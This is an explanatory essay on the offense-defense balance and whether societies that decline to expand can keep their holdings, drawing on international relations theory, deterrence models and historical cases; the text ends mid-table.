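# The Offense-Defense Balance and Whether Restrained Actors Can Hold What They Have

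## The question and the ideas it rests on

The offense-defense balance describes how hard it is to take or destroy something compared with protecting it. The concept comes from the study of war and international relations, where political scientists have used it mainly to explain why states arm and why they fight. People who write about the very long-term future also use it to ask whether a society that declines to expand can keep what it has while others around it expand.

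If two societies learn to send settlers to other stars at the same time, one might wait, to work out what to use the resources of space for before doing anything irreversible, while the other starts settling at once. *For A Deep Reflection* defends waiting with the modest argument that a decision of cosmic importance deserves the best decision-makers available, and that future AI will probably decide better than present-day humans can. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, a blog post against such a pause, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quoted supporters' suggestions for its length, which ranged from centuries to millions of years. A society that waited that long would give its rival a long head start.

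### The selection argument and a reply to it

The selection argument is the general form of this worry. Many actors with different values compete for resources, and nobody can make them all hold back. Those who most value growth and power invest more of their resources in gaining more, so they outgrow everyone who spends on other things. Given enough time, they control nearly everything, leaving those who held back with little influence over the future.

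Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked this out for the settlement of space, using an economic model in which the colonists who can keep up the highest speed come to make up the leading edge. In another essay, *The Great Filter*, he says that others come to outnumber colonists who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate". This can happen without anyone planning or liking it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, offers the spread of farming as a historical case. Farming produced more food per area of land than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if anyone had been able to choose.

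The argument applies only if actors cannot bind one another. Hanson (2008) made this condition explicit, arguing that which "personalities" prevail among our descendants depends on how strongly those descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi therefore identifies three things that could stop the process. A world government could ban the practices that win, a group of powers could agree to forgo them, or defense could have so strong an advantage that each society can run its own affairs without regard to its competitors.

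A restrained actor is a state, group or civilization that chooses not to take territory or resources beyond what it holds, though it could. An expansionist actor takes unclaimed or contested resources as fast as it can. Defense that takes few resources appeals to a restrained actor because, unlike governments and treaties, it does not need the expansionist actor's cooperation. The restrained actor would fortify what it has, let the others race for more, and still be there when the race ends.

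How well easy defense answers the selection argument depends on the version of the argument. In Hanson's 1998 model, the first colonists to land on a site get it, and colonists never rob one another. The model also leaves out differences in how hard sites are to defend. Fast colonists win because they reach empty sites sooner, and strong defenses don't change that. Easy defense answers a different concern, that an expansionist actor will run out of unclaimed territory and then try to take what others hold.

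### What an actor may hold back from

A restrained actor, in the sense above, is one that holds back from taking territory and resources. People tend to confuse this with other kinds of restraint, such as holding back from developing some technology, using force, or shaping what other people value. An actor can show restraint about territory and resources with or without these other kinds. For example, a society that never expands beyond its borders could run the world's best laboratories, while a society that conquers freely could ban a technology at home on religious grounds.

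Staying at home leaves a society's defenses intact, at least at first. Giving up technology is more dangerous, because the argument that defense takes fewer resources than attack usually assumes that both sides have the best equipment. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, concludes that in a war between two galaxies the attacker would need far more resources than the defender. But his galaxies are evenly matched, and both have reached technological maturity, the state in which there is almost nothing useful left to invent. He thinks an attacker would need far fewer resources to obliterate a young or inexperienced civilization, and could do it with a single surprise strike.

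Renouncing force can mean refusing even to shoot down a missile, which leaves a society with practically no defense. It can also mean refusing only to retaliate, in which case the society keeps its defenses but gives up the threat of striking back.

Restraint about values differs from the other kinds because a society can lose its character through it without losing any territory. If its members will not try to win over outsiders, but outsiders try to win them over, only the outsiders' ideas spread. Millidge's result does not cover this danger because he assumes a unified civilization that corrects its own errors everywhere, so an enemy has little chance of winning over parts of it.

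### Surviving, keeping a holding and keeping a share

Whether a restrained actor has lost also depends on what it wanted. It may want only to survive. Or it may want to keep its holding (the territory, matter and energy it already controls) or its share (its holding as a fraction of everything anyone controls). Foragers who moved off their land ahead of the farmers survived but lost their holding. An actor can also keep its holding while its share shrinks, as some arithmetic with the two societies shows.

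Suppose their region contains 100 star systems. Each society has 10 and the other 80 are empty. The reflecting society stays at 10. The expanding one doubles every thousand years, to 20, then 40, then 80, and soon afterwards takes the last 10 empty systems. At the start the reflecting society had half of all settled systems. It has a third after one thousand years, a fifth after two thousand, a ninth after three thousand, and a tenth once the region is full. In general, an actor with a fixed holding H and a rival whose holding at time t is R(t) has a share of

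H / (H + R(t)),

which falls whenever the rival grows. Nobody has fired a shot or taken a single star from the reflecting society. What it has lost is the 40 extra systems it could have had by keeping pace.

Assadi suggests the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean as a human example. Until the early modern period, farming peoples could not sail well enough to reach some remote islands, so foragers there carried on as before, and some Andamanese still live this way. Assadi treats their isolation as, in effect, a strong defensive advantage. The islanders kept what they had for a long time, but they lacked what Assadi wants from defense, which is the power to ignore competitors "without ceding the opportunity to determine what will happen in the future". They determined what happened only on their own islands, while farmers, and later industrial states, did so nearly everywhere else. The islanders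 were protected by the poor quality of other people's ships rather than by their own efforts, and they lost that protection when the ships improved.

Millidge's picture of space has the same split. He argues that once a mature civilization fills a galaxy, others will find it extremely hard to dislodge. A latecomer therefore cannot fight its way into inhabited territory, so he thinks it very important for early civilizations to settle quickly if they want a large share. Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, puts the settlement phase, when someone first takes the unclaimed resources, at a few million years. He expects it to decide almost entirely who has what from then on.

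Easy defense would not fully rescue restrained actors, because the conditions that protect the reflecting society's 10 systems also protect the expanding society's 90. The reflecting society would keep its 10 systems but permanently lose the rest of its share. If attack were easy, somebody might in principle win that share back, but the 10 systems would also be in danger.

Losing a share of the universe's resources matters to a community that cares how most of the universe is used, for example because it wants as many happy lives or as little suffering as possible. A community that only wants to live well on its own territory can accept the loss. But if its share becomes small enough, that territory may eventually be at risk too, since a rival with vastly more resources can attack even when attacking uses up more resources than defending.

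The gap could open well before anyone reaches another star, even if the leading power loses none of its factories. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a weaker power on Earth that puts its effort into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its output. The commenter reckons that Earth's entire economy could not compete with the swarm, so the swarm's owner would control the future.

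### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Defense has the advantage when an attacker must spend more to take something than the defender spends to protect it. The balance can shift even if the weapons stay the same. In the simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment favors attack while spending is low and defense once spending is high enough. Some people hope to shift the balance on purpose by choosing which technologies to build. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* says this aim has become popular in debates about AI and biosecurity, and gives the "defensive acceleration" agenda of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin as its standard form.

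A restrained actor would rather not fight, so it wants to deter attackers. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail or too difficult to carry out. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, whether or not the attack succeeds. Millidge's defender uses both. For denial, it uses lasers to nudge incoming projectiles off course, which takes far less energy than the attacker used to launch them. For punishment, it keeps a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack, so that it can bombard the attacker's galaxy in turn. As Wiblin points out, this capability does not help anyone survive the first strike, so it has to discourage the attacker in advance.

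An actor that arms to defend itself makes others less secure, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. The standard treatment is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on his theory, describes the resulting spiral, in which states that want only safety end up in competition and even at war. A restrained actor is exposed to this because outsiders can see its equipment but not its intentions. The lasers that deflect projectiles in Millidge's scenario could also burn a neighbor's planets, and a peaceful civilization might want much the same machinery just to send power around its own galaxy.

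Jervis held that the security dilemma eases when defense has the advantage, and also when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. Big lasers don't meet the second condition, even if they defend cheaply. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* supports the first point with a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, both states do best when the defensive advantage is high, because a light burden of arms is then enough to keep the peace. Surprisingly, their welfare falls and then rises as attack gets easier, so they do worst somewhere in the middle.

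### Copying the competitor

Another answer to the selection argument is to join the race and keep one's values. It rests on the assumption, discussed in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games, where a player can sometimes prove that an opponent has no winning strategy by showing how to use that strategy first.

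Applied to space, the idea is that a society that wants happy lives can expand just as fast as one that wants only territory, and turn to making happy lives afterwards. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012. The argument also assumes that defense takes few resources, because the society must be safe from its rivals before it can stop competing with them. It does not support restraint, though, because Shulman's society gets its full share by taking full part in the land grab, which the reflecting society stays out of.

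Copying a competitor works best when that competitor wants resources in order to do something with them. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described competitors with locust-like values, who prize growth and resource consumption for their own sake. Such an actor might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A society that wanted to use the galaxy for some other purpose could match that pace only by burning up most of it too.

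Bargaining also fails with a locust-like actor. Two actors who both have uses for a galaxy lose by burning it, so each has a reason to agree to slow down. A locust-like actor counts the burning as a gain and has nothing to trade. This rules out a voluntary agreement, one of the three safeguards Assadi lists, so a restrained actor with such a neighbor must rely on its own defenses unless some authority is strong enough to keep the neighbor in check.

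## How the balance between attack and defense is measured

Whether a restrained actor can rely on its own defenses depends on how much safety its spending buys. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, defense has the advantage.

Jervis also included in the balance the question of whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. The answers to this question and the one about cost often go together, but they matter at different times. The cost of offsetting a rival's forces drives arms races, which take years, while the gain from striking first matters in a crisis. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), argued for treating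 first-strike advantage as a separate concept, which leaves only the question about cost in the balance.

Jervis expected arms races to die down when defense has the advantage. Suppose each side can offset two units of the other's arms spending with one of its own, and neither can tell whether the other's new arms are meant for attack. If a rival adds 10 units, the state adds 5, the rival adds 2.5, and the additions keep halving, so their combined additions never exceed 20. If it takes two units to offset one, the state answers the same 10 units with 20, the rival adds 40, and the additions keep doubling until one side runs out of money.

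### Telling offensive arms from defensive ones

Jervis's other variable is whether the arms that protect a state differ from the arms that attack. A fort can protect a state but can't cross a border to attack another. Russia built its railroads to a wider gauge than its neighbors did, which slowed any army crossing the frontier, including Russia's own. Mobile weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles covering the battlefield. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis disagreed, though he accepted that many cases have no clear answer.

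Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection. | The security dilemma remains but is milder. Peaceful states can usually all be safe at once. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming each other, but aggression may still succeed. Aggressors give warning by what they buy. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

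A restrained actor does worst in the top left of the table. Even states there that would gladly give up expansion for guaranteed safety must behave like aggressors, so restraint is hardly an option. Wars also tend to be short, and a state cannot wait for clear evidence of a threat before it arms. Because short wars are also smaller and use fewer resources, the states modeled in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* do not fare worst there, but a state that loses its territory benefits little from this.

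Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right cell of his table, where defense has the advantage but defensive forces are hard to tell apart from offensive ones. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies that defend forts can also leave them to attack.

When defensive arms look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognize one another by what they buy. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a split over how far to trust such signals, between defensive realists, whose theory allows a state to infer another's intentions from its forces, and offensive realists, who think aggressors' incentives make such inferences hopeless. Hitler's western fortifications were real defenses, but they also freed Germany to threaten other countries. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once the fortifications were finished and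 France could not enter Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies.

Geography matters as much as weapons do. An attacker can get only part of its army across an ocean or a mountain range at a time, and those troops are vulnerable on the way. States have sometimes made agreements that strengthen such barriers. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. As a result, Japan would have trouble fighting far from home, and an American fleet would have to cross the ocean without protected bases.

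### A ratio of costs

Glaser and Kaufmann turned the question about dollars into a ratio. They divided the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed there. This is the cost ratio k, and it gives a simple test. If D is what the defender spends on protection and A is what the attacker can bring to bear, a holding is safe when

k × D > A.

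Suppose a small country has forces worth $4 billion, in terrain where k is 3, so taking it would require forces worth $12 billion. Its neighbor has forces worth $30 billion but needs $20 billion of them on other borders. That leaves $10 billion for an attack, so the country is safe. If the neighbor then settles a quarrel elsewhere and frees another $5 billion, it can attack with $15 billion. The country is no longer safe, even though k is still 3 and nobody's weapons have changed. It needs forces worth more than $5 billion to be safe again.

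The test also shows how much a cost advantage helps against a richer opponent. If an expansionist actor has nine times the income of a restrained one and spends 5 percent of it on attacking forces, then at k = 3 the restrained actor must spend more than 15 percent of its own income to hold what it has. At k = 9, it just breaks even by spending 5 percent, the same share as the attacker. In both cases, the amount it must spend rises as the attacker's income grows.

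Conquest almost always takes more than defense does, so k for conquest is nearly always above 1. The term "offense-dominant" can therefore mislead, because political scientists often use it to mean only that attack was easier than usual. Whether a restrained actor passes the test also depends on the size of its rivals, so it could pass in an "offense-dominant" period if they were small enough and fail in a "defense-dominant" one if they were large.

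### Can anyone know the ratio?

Critics doubt that technology sets any such ratio, or that anyone can know it in time to use it. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Keir Lieber tested the common rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. His cases were railroads, late nineteenth-century artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that technology was a poor guide to how wars went and to why leaders started them.

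Stephen Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), argued that how an army uses its weapons matters more than which weapons it has. In the spring of 1918 German troops broke through British lines with largely the same kinds of weapons that had produced more than three years of stalemate. They had learned to use short, surprise bombardments and to advance in small groups from cover to cover. In July 1944 a British armored attack near Caen, with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, stalled against a defense several miles deep. If Biddle is right, k belongs to a particular pair of armies, and an actor can learn little about its own case from the period's technology.

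Lieber's evidence against technology alone doesn't refute Glaser and Kaufmann's version of the balance, because they define it for a pair of states and count geography and nationalism alongside technology. They also assume that each side uses its forces as well as it can, and treat differences in skill separately. This keeps the concept simple, but it means that k is calculated for a competent army, which a society that has not fought for generations may not have.

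Measuring k in advance is the harder problem. Before 1914, European leaders thought attack had a large advantage and expected a quick, easy war, but trenches and machine guns gave defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis in effect places the leaders' beliefs in the worst corner of his table, though the technology would have allowed the best one. He thought that if leaders had understood the technology, even Germany, with powerful enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure with strong defenses. Drawing on that war, France and Britain expected defense to dominate again, but in 1940 German tanks broke through.

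Sometimes even a war doesn't settle whether attack or defense has the advantage. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that a peaceful state should buy $20,000 missiles instead of $500,000 tanks, because the missiles destroyed so many of the vehicles they were fired at. Closer study cast doubt on this, and five years after the war Jervis could give no firm judgment.

Glaser and Kaufmann reply that military planners routinely estimate the results of campaigns, and that measuring the balance is no harder. That is a fair answer if a rough estimate is enough, and a restrained actor can manage with one by planning for the low end of the range. If it faces an attacker with 10 units and knows only that k lies between 2 and 5, it should spend more than 5 units, whereas a confident estimate of 5 would have let it spend just over 2. Planning this way does not protect it if k falls outside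 the range anyone considered, as happened to France in 1940.

### Why the ratio changes as both sides spend more

The test so far treats k as fixed. Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that must invest $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, a balance of 3 to 1. Taken literally, this implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, and that the ratio stays the same at higher levels of spending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show why the ratio need not stay the same.

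They start with a function that gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They then find the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success against a given D. Their measure is D divided by that smallest A, or 1/k, so a higher number means an easier attack.

If a defender can afford to wall off only half its border, an attacker can walk around the wall. Doubling the spending closes the border, which gives far more than twice the protection. In the 1930s, France built the Maginot Line along much of its border with Germany but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the Germans invaded through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

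Their model of an invasion makes this precise. The border has N points where an attack might come. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, with D/N at each. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only so many troops can usefully crowd into one place, and M is that limit. Defenders have an edge in the fighting itself, so the attacker must outnumber them B to 1 at a point to break through. At each point it attacks in full strength, the force that gets through is

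M − B × D/N.

The paper's illustration has ten points, B is 2, and one unit of force is the most that can fit at a single point. Suppose the defender has 2.5 units spread evenly, so each point has 0.25. The attacker sends a full unit to one point, loses 0.5 and gets 0.5 through. Two such attacks get a whole unit through, so 2 units of attack beat 2.5 units of defense, and k is 0.8. The same calculation at other levels gives the following results.

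| Defender's total force | Attacker's force needed to get one unit through | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | no force is enough | no limit |

As both sides' forces grow, the advantage shifts from the defender to the attacker and back, even though the weapons stay the same. When forces are smallest, k is high mainly because the attacker needs at least one whole unit to send through. As both sides grow, the attacker can exploit thinly held points. Eventually the defender has enough troops to hold every point well.

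The last row matters most for a restrained actor. With 5 units the defender has half a unit at each point, and the largest attacking force that fits there loses everything. An attacker with a hundred times the resources would fail too, because it has nowhere to put the extra troops. In this model a defender needs only a fixed number of units, N × M/B, to be completely safe, however large its rival becomes. A shorter border reduces that number.

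That conclusion depends heavily on the limit to crowding and on the war having a single round. A rich attacker that could send repeated waves might wear the defender down. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. They did test some other simplifications, such as the absence of reinforcements, and found that the pattern held under reasonable changes.

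The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the model fairly well. The Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many possible landing places, and so outnumbered them on the beaches where they landed. The Allies still suffered several times the Germans' casualties, and Sword Beach was so congested that more troops might not have helped. Germany could have held every plausible beach if both sides had had much larger forces, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland if both forces had been much smaller.

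The same rise and fall appears whenever the attacker has a limited number of ways in and the defender can eventually cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it in the search for software vulnerabilities, where a defender who searches hard enough leaves the attacker few to find.

Missiles aimed at a warship seem to behave differently. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and the ship fires two at every incoming missile. Each missile then has a 4 percent chance of getting through (0.2 × 0.2). If the attacker fires 50 missiles and every one that gets through hits, the ship can expect 2 hits. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the ship doubles its interceptors, the ship can expect 4 hits, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. To reverse this, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but they would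 get in one another's way long before they were that dense.

Drones might be better at forming such a wall, because they can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. The paper calls this plausible but far from certain. Whether drones can do this will matter more as automation lets each side field many more weapons, since that moves both sides along the curve much as bigger budgets would. A restrained actor therefore needs to know k at the level of spending it can afford, and whether its kind of defense can reach the point where additional attackers make no difference.

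### Taking and wrecking

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio measures the cost of taking territory, but an attacker may only want to ruin it, which can require fewer people and less equipment. For example, one person with a torch can burn a granary whose grain would take wagons and guards to carry off.

The difference came up in the online discussion under Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). A commenter argued that defense would probably have the advantage in space. Another reader asked how that could be true if someone could set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter answered that "defense dominant" meant only that whoever reaches resources first can keep them from others who want them with little effort. The commenter put vacuum decay in a separate category because it gets nobody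 any resources.

This is a sensible way to use the term, but it gives a restrained actor less assurance than it seems to. Suppose a holding has 3 units of defense and k is 4, so that taking it requires 12 units. Suppose also that destroying it requires only half as many units as the defender has, or 1.5. An attacker with 2 units, fewer than the defender has, could not take the holding but could still destroy it.

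Destroying a holding needs a separate ratio from seizing it, and a separate estimate of who would want to do it. An expansionist actor that wants the territory has a reason to leave it intact, but it might destroy a holding to get rid of a rival. An actor with a grudge might destroy a place it has no use for. Spending more may not help the defender. In the missile model, the attacker only wants to sink the warship, and the warship's position gets worse as both sides buy more.

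## Deterrence by denial and by punishment for an actor that does not expand

A restrained actor wants potential attackers to foresee the likely result of a war and decide against starting one, so that its defenses are never tested. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished this aim, deterrence, from defense, first in a 1959 paper and then in his book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). In a passage Yamashita quotes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, defense reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, while deterrence works on the enemy's intentions. A border fort can do both, but a missile aimed at the attacker's capital can't stop an army, so it protects its owner only if the attacker takes the threat seriously.

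### The attacker's calculation

An attacker has to weigh its chance of success (p), the value of the prize (V), the cost of attacking (C), the chance that the victim retaliates (q) and the damage it would then suffer (D, which here no longer means the defender's spending). Attacking pays when

p × V > C + q × D.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the attack costs 20 and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of success. With no threat of retaliation, the attack has an expected value of 40. The defender can remove that incentive by denial, with defenses that halve the chance of success and double the cost of attacking. It can instead use punishment, leaving its defenses as they are and threatening retaliation that would do 100 in damage and that the attacker considers 50 percent likely.

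| | p × V | C | q × D | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 60 | 20 | 0 | +40 |
| **Denial** | 30 | 40 | 0 | −10 |
| **Punishment** | 60 | 20 | 50 | −10 |

Denial and punishment are equally effective here. Denial works if the attacker puts its chance of success below 40 percent, and punishment works if it puts the chance of retaliation above 40 percent. The defender must therefore appear strong enough to defeat an attack if it relies on denial, or willing to retaliate if it relies on punishment.

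It is hard to look strong with conventional weapons. *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?* (Wirtz 2018) calls conventional threats "contestable" because the attacker can hope to defeat the forces meant to carry them out. After the quiet first months of the war in the west, Hitler attacked once he believed that fast armored attacks would make the French and British collapse. Before invading Kuwait, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that he did not fear a response, since Americans would not accept 10,000 casualties a day. In the example, an attacker that convinces itself it has a 70 percent chance of success will attack even the well-defended holding.

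### Which suits a restrained actor better

A restrained actor has less trouble than most convincing others that it will fight back. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A threat to fight abroad takes work to make credible, but a threat to defend the homeland is credible even if unstated, and an actor that protects only its own territory needs only that threat.

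A threat to retaliate is harder to believe than a threat to defend. Once an attack has succeeded, striking the attacker's cities recovers nothing and may provoke another attack, so a sensible government might decide against it. Schelling's remedy was to give up the choice in advance. He cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine so that they plainly could not retreat. A state could similarly make its retaliation automatic, but then a false alarm might trigger it. Soldiers defending a border don't need to commit themselves this way, because an invader has to fight them to get through.

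Deterrence by punishment often means threatening an opponent's population and industry, according to a definition by John Mearsheimer that the Atlantic Council quotes. This creates a further problem for an actor that refuses to harm civilians. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence* that it can be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out, because the intention prevents the war. But people who know they would never retaliate can hardly intend to, and their rivals may know it too. Suppose an attack is worth 40 to a rival who sees a 10 percent chance of retaliation. A threat to inflict damage of 100 then lowers the attack's expected value by only 10. The threatened damage would have to exceed 400 to deter the rival, and a larger massacre is even less believable from people with scruples. They could threaten military bases or trade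 instead, but this usually means threatening less damage.

Punishment also works badly against small or disguised attacks. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) points to limited land grabs that are over before anyone has decided whether they are worth a war. The victim must then force the attacker to leave, which Schelling thought inherently harder than persuading it not to invade. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) argues that denial has an advantage because it depends less on identifying the attacker, and because a state can demonstrate its defenses in exercises more easily than its will to retaliate.

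If deterrence fails, the forces meant to deny the attacker its prize can still do so. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argued that an army gets results by fighting, whereas the power to hurt works best before it is used. A defender that has to use its power to hurt has already failed to prevent the attack, and its best remaining hope is to make the attacker stop by threatening more harm.

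Denial also usually alarms neighbors less. Sea mines and bunkers cannot reach a neighbor's cities, while almost any weapon that could punish a neighbor could also start a war. But even defensive systems can look threatening. The United States says Golden Dome, a planned missile defense that would reportedly include interceptors in orbit, is meant to protect its homeland. China's foreign ministry has denounced its "strong offensive nature", as Zoha Naser reports in Small Wars Journal's *The Importance of Revisiting Deterrence in the Space Domain* (2026). By protecting a state's own cities, missile defense makes it safer for that state to attack others, much as Hitler's western fortifications did.

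Punishment is attractive mainly because it is cheap. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) examines how a defender should split a fixed budget between denial and punishment. In Nakao's model the stronger side has a disproportionate advantage in battle, so a little denial achieves almost nothing, while each unit of punishment hurts the attacker by the same amount. In his numerical example the attacker has 2 units of fighting forces. A defender with 1 unit would win one time in nine, one with 2 units would win half the time, and one with 3 units would win about three times in four. The defender does best to spend everything on punishment if it can afford less than about 1.5 units, and everything on denial if it can afford between about 1.5 and 2.9. Beyond that, extra denial adds so little that the rest of the budget should go to punishment. Nakao cites North Korea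 as a weak defender, Germany, Italy and Japan as middling ones, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as strong ones.

If an actor stays at 2 units while its attacker grows from 2 to 4, the actor's chance of winning falls from a half to a ninth, and punishment becomes a better deterrent than denial under Nakao's formulas. The model treats punishment as certain, however. Under the same formulas, if the attacker thinks retaliation is less than about 28 percent likely, denial still deters it more, though neither deters it much. An attacker could easily have such doubts about an actor with scruples. Nakao's model also makes victory depend on total forces, whereas in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model a defender with enough troops at every point can be safe from a rival of any size.

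### Countries that relied on territorial defense

Finland relied on denial against the far larger Soviet Union in 1939, but its defenses did not deter an invasion because the Soviets expected to win within weeks. Finland then inflicted such heavy losses that the Soviet Union settled for about a tenth of its territory and left the country independent. More than 100,000 Soviet soldiers died, against about 25,000 Finns. After the Cold War, Finland kept conscription and a large trained reserve when many European countries gave them up. It still joined NATO in 2023, which suggests that its leaders did not think territorial defense was enough.

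Switzerland is a more favorable example for denial, since Germany drew up plans to invade it in 1940 and never used them. The Swiss had mobilized several hundred thousand men and planned to hold out in the Alps. But Germany also had other wars to fight and benefited from trade with Switzerland, so nobody can say how much the Swiss army mattered. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023) compares this general problem to Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark, since it is rarely clear why an attack never came. Israel's defenses raise the same doubt. A book on denial describes how Israel turned from punitive operations to static defenses as the operations became less effective, but its reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* objects that the book never shows an enemy giving up an attack because of those defenses.

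Both kinds of deterrence failed in Ukraine in 2022. Western governments threatened Russia with heavy sanctions, a form of punishment, and Ukraine's army had improved greatly since 2014, but Russia still invaded. Quillette's *Deterrence after Ukraine* (2022) criticizes commentators who had ruled out an invasion and then called Putin irrational, as if no calculation could have deterred him. Attacking can be rational for a leader who expects the defender to collapse quickly. In the table, attacking the well-defended holding is worth 50 at a 90 percent chance of success.

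After deterrence failed, Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back from Kyiv within weeks and retook large areas that autumn, although Russia kept much of the south and east. The sanctions did not make Russia withdraw. Ukraine received a great deal of Western equipment and intelligence, which a restrained actor without foreign partners could not count on.

Proposals for Taiwan try to make this kind of resistance visible in advance. The "porcupine" approach favors large numbers of sea mines, mobile anti-ship missiles and other small weapons over a few expensive ships and jets. These weapons could strike an invasion fleet as it crossed the strait but pose little danger to mainland cities. They would do less against a blockade, which requires no landing. Some American planners go further and want the ability to destroy hundreds of Chinese vessels within days. War on the Rocks' *Kill ’Em All?*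 warns that such plans could backfire.

### What the statistics show

Most statistical studies of deterrence examine crises in which one state tried to protect another. Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) compared 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 and found that deterrence tended to succeed where the local military balance favored the defender. The overall strategic balance had no systematic effect. This fits deterrence by denial, since local forces are the ones that can stop an invasion.

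Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, analyzed 58 crises between 1885 and 1983, 24 of which ended in an attack. They too found that attackers were less inclined to fight when the forces on the spot, or available soon, favored the defender. Restrained bargaining also helped, through firm but flexible diplomacy and military preparations that matched the attacker's without exceeding them. But attackers were more inclined to fight when the defender's side had greater long-term potential in industry and population. They may have wanted to strike before that potential became armies, as some German officials did with Russia before 1914. If so, a rich but lightly armed society cannot rely on its ability to rearm. Their model reproduces more than 96 percent of attackers' decisions, but it estimates 21 coefficients from 58 crises, so the close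 fit is weak evidence.

These studies also miss the attacks that deterrence prevented before a crisis began. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, used this omission to explain why alliances seem to make deterrence fail. An attacker that expects the defender's ally to fight will usually not start a crisis, so the crises that do occur involve attackers who are ready for war.

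Research on American forces abroad avoids part of this problem because it also covers peacetime. Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, found the clearest signs of deterrence for heavy ground forces stationed near the protected country, and little or none for air and naval forces. Martini, Radin and colleagues (2023), in *Deterring Russia and Iran*, found no significant effect from bomber flights and short naval visits, which might even encourage adversaries to test limits. Heavy ground forces are the natural tool of denial, but they can also threaten an adversary's government. Frederick and colleagues note that Iraq's government feared American ground troops in 1994 because they could overthrow it.

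Nakao cites two studies that compared denial and punishment directly, Pape's (1996) on bombing and Toft and Zhukov's (2012) on the North Caucasus. Both found denial more effective, but they examined wars already under way, where the aim was to make an opponent give in. The evidence as a whole favors denial, but little of it concerns a state that only defends itself.

### Attackers that do not mind losses

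Every threat so far assumes that the attacker minds being hurt. Let w be the weight it gives to its own losses, from 1 for an attacker that counts them in full to 0 for one that ignores them. Attacking then pays when

p × V > w × (C + q × D).

With the numbers used earlier, the value of attacking changes as follows.

| Weight on losses (w) | Against denial | Against punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
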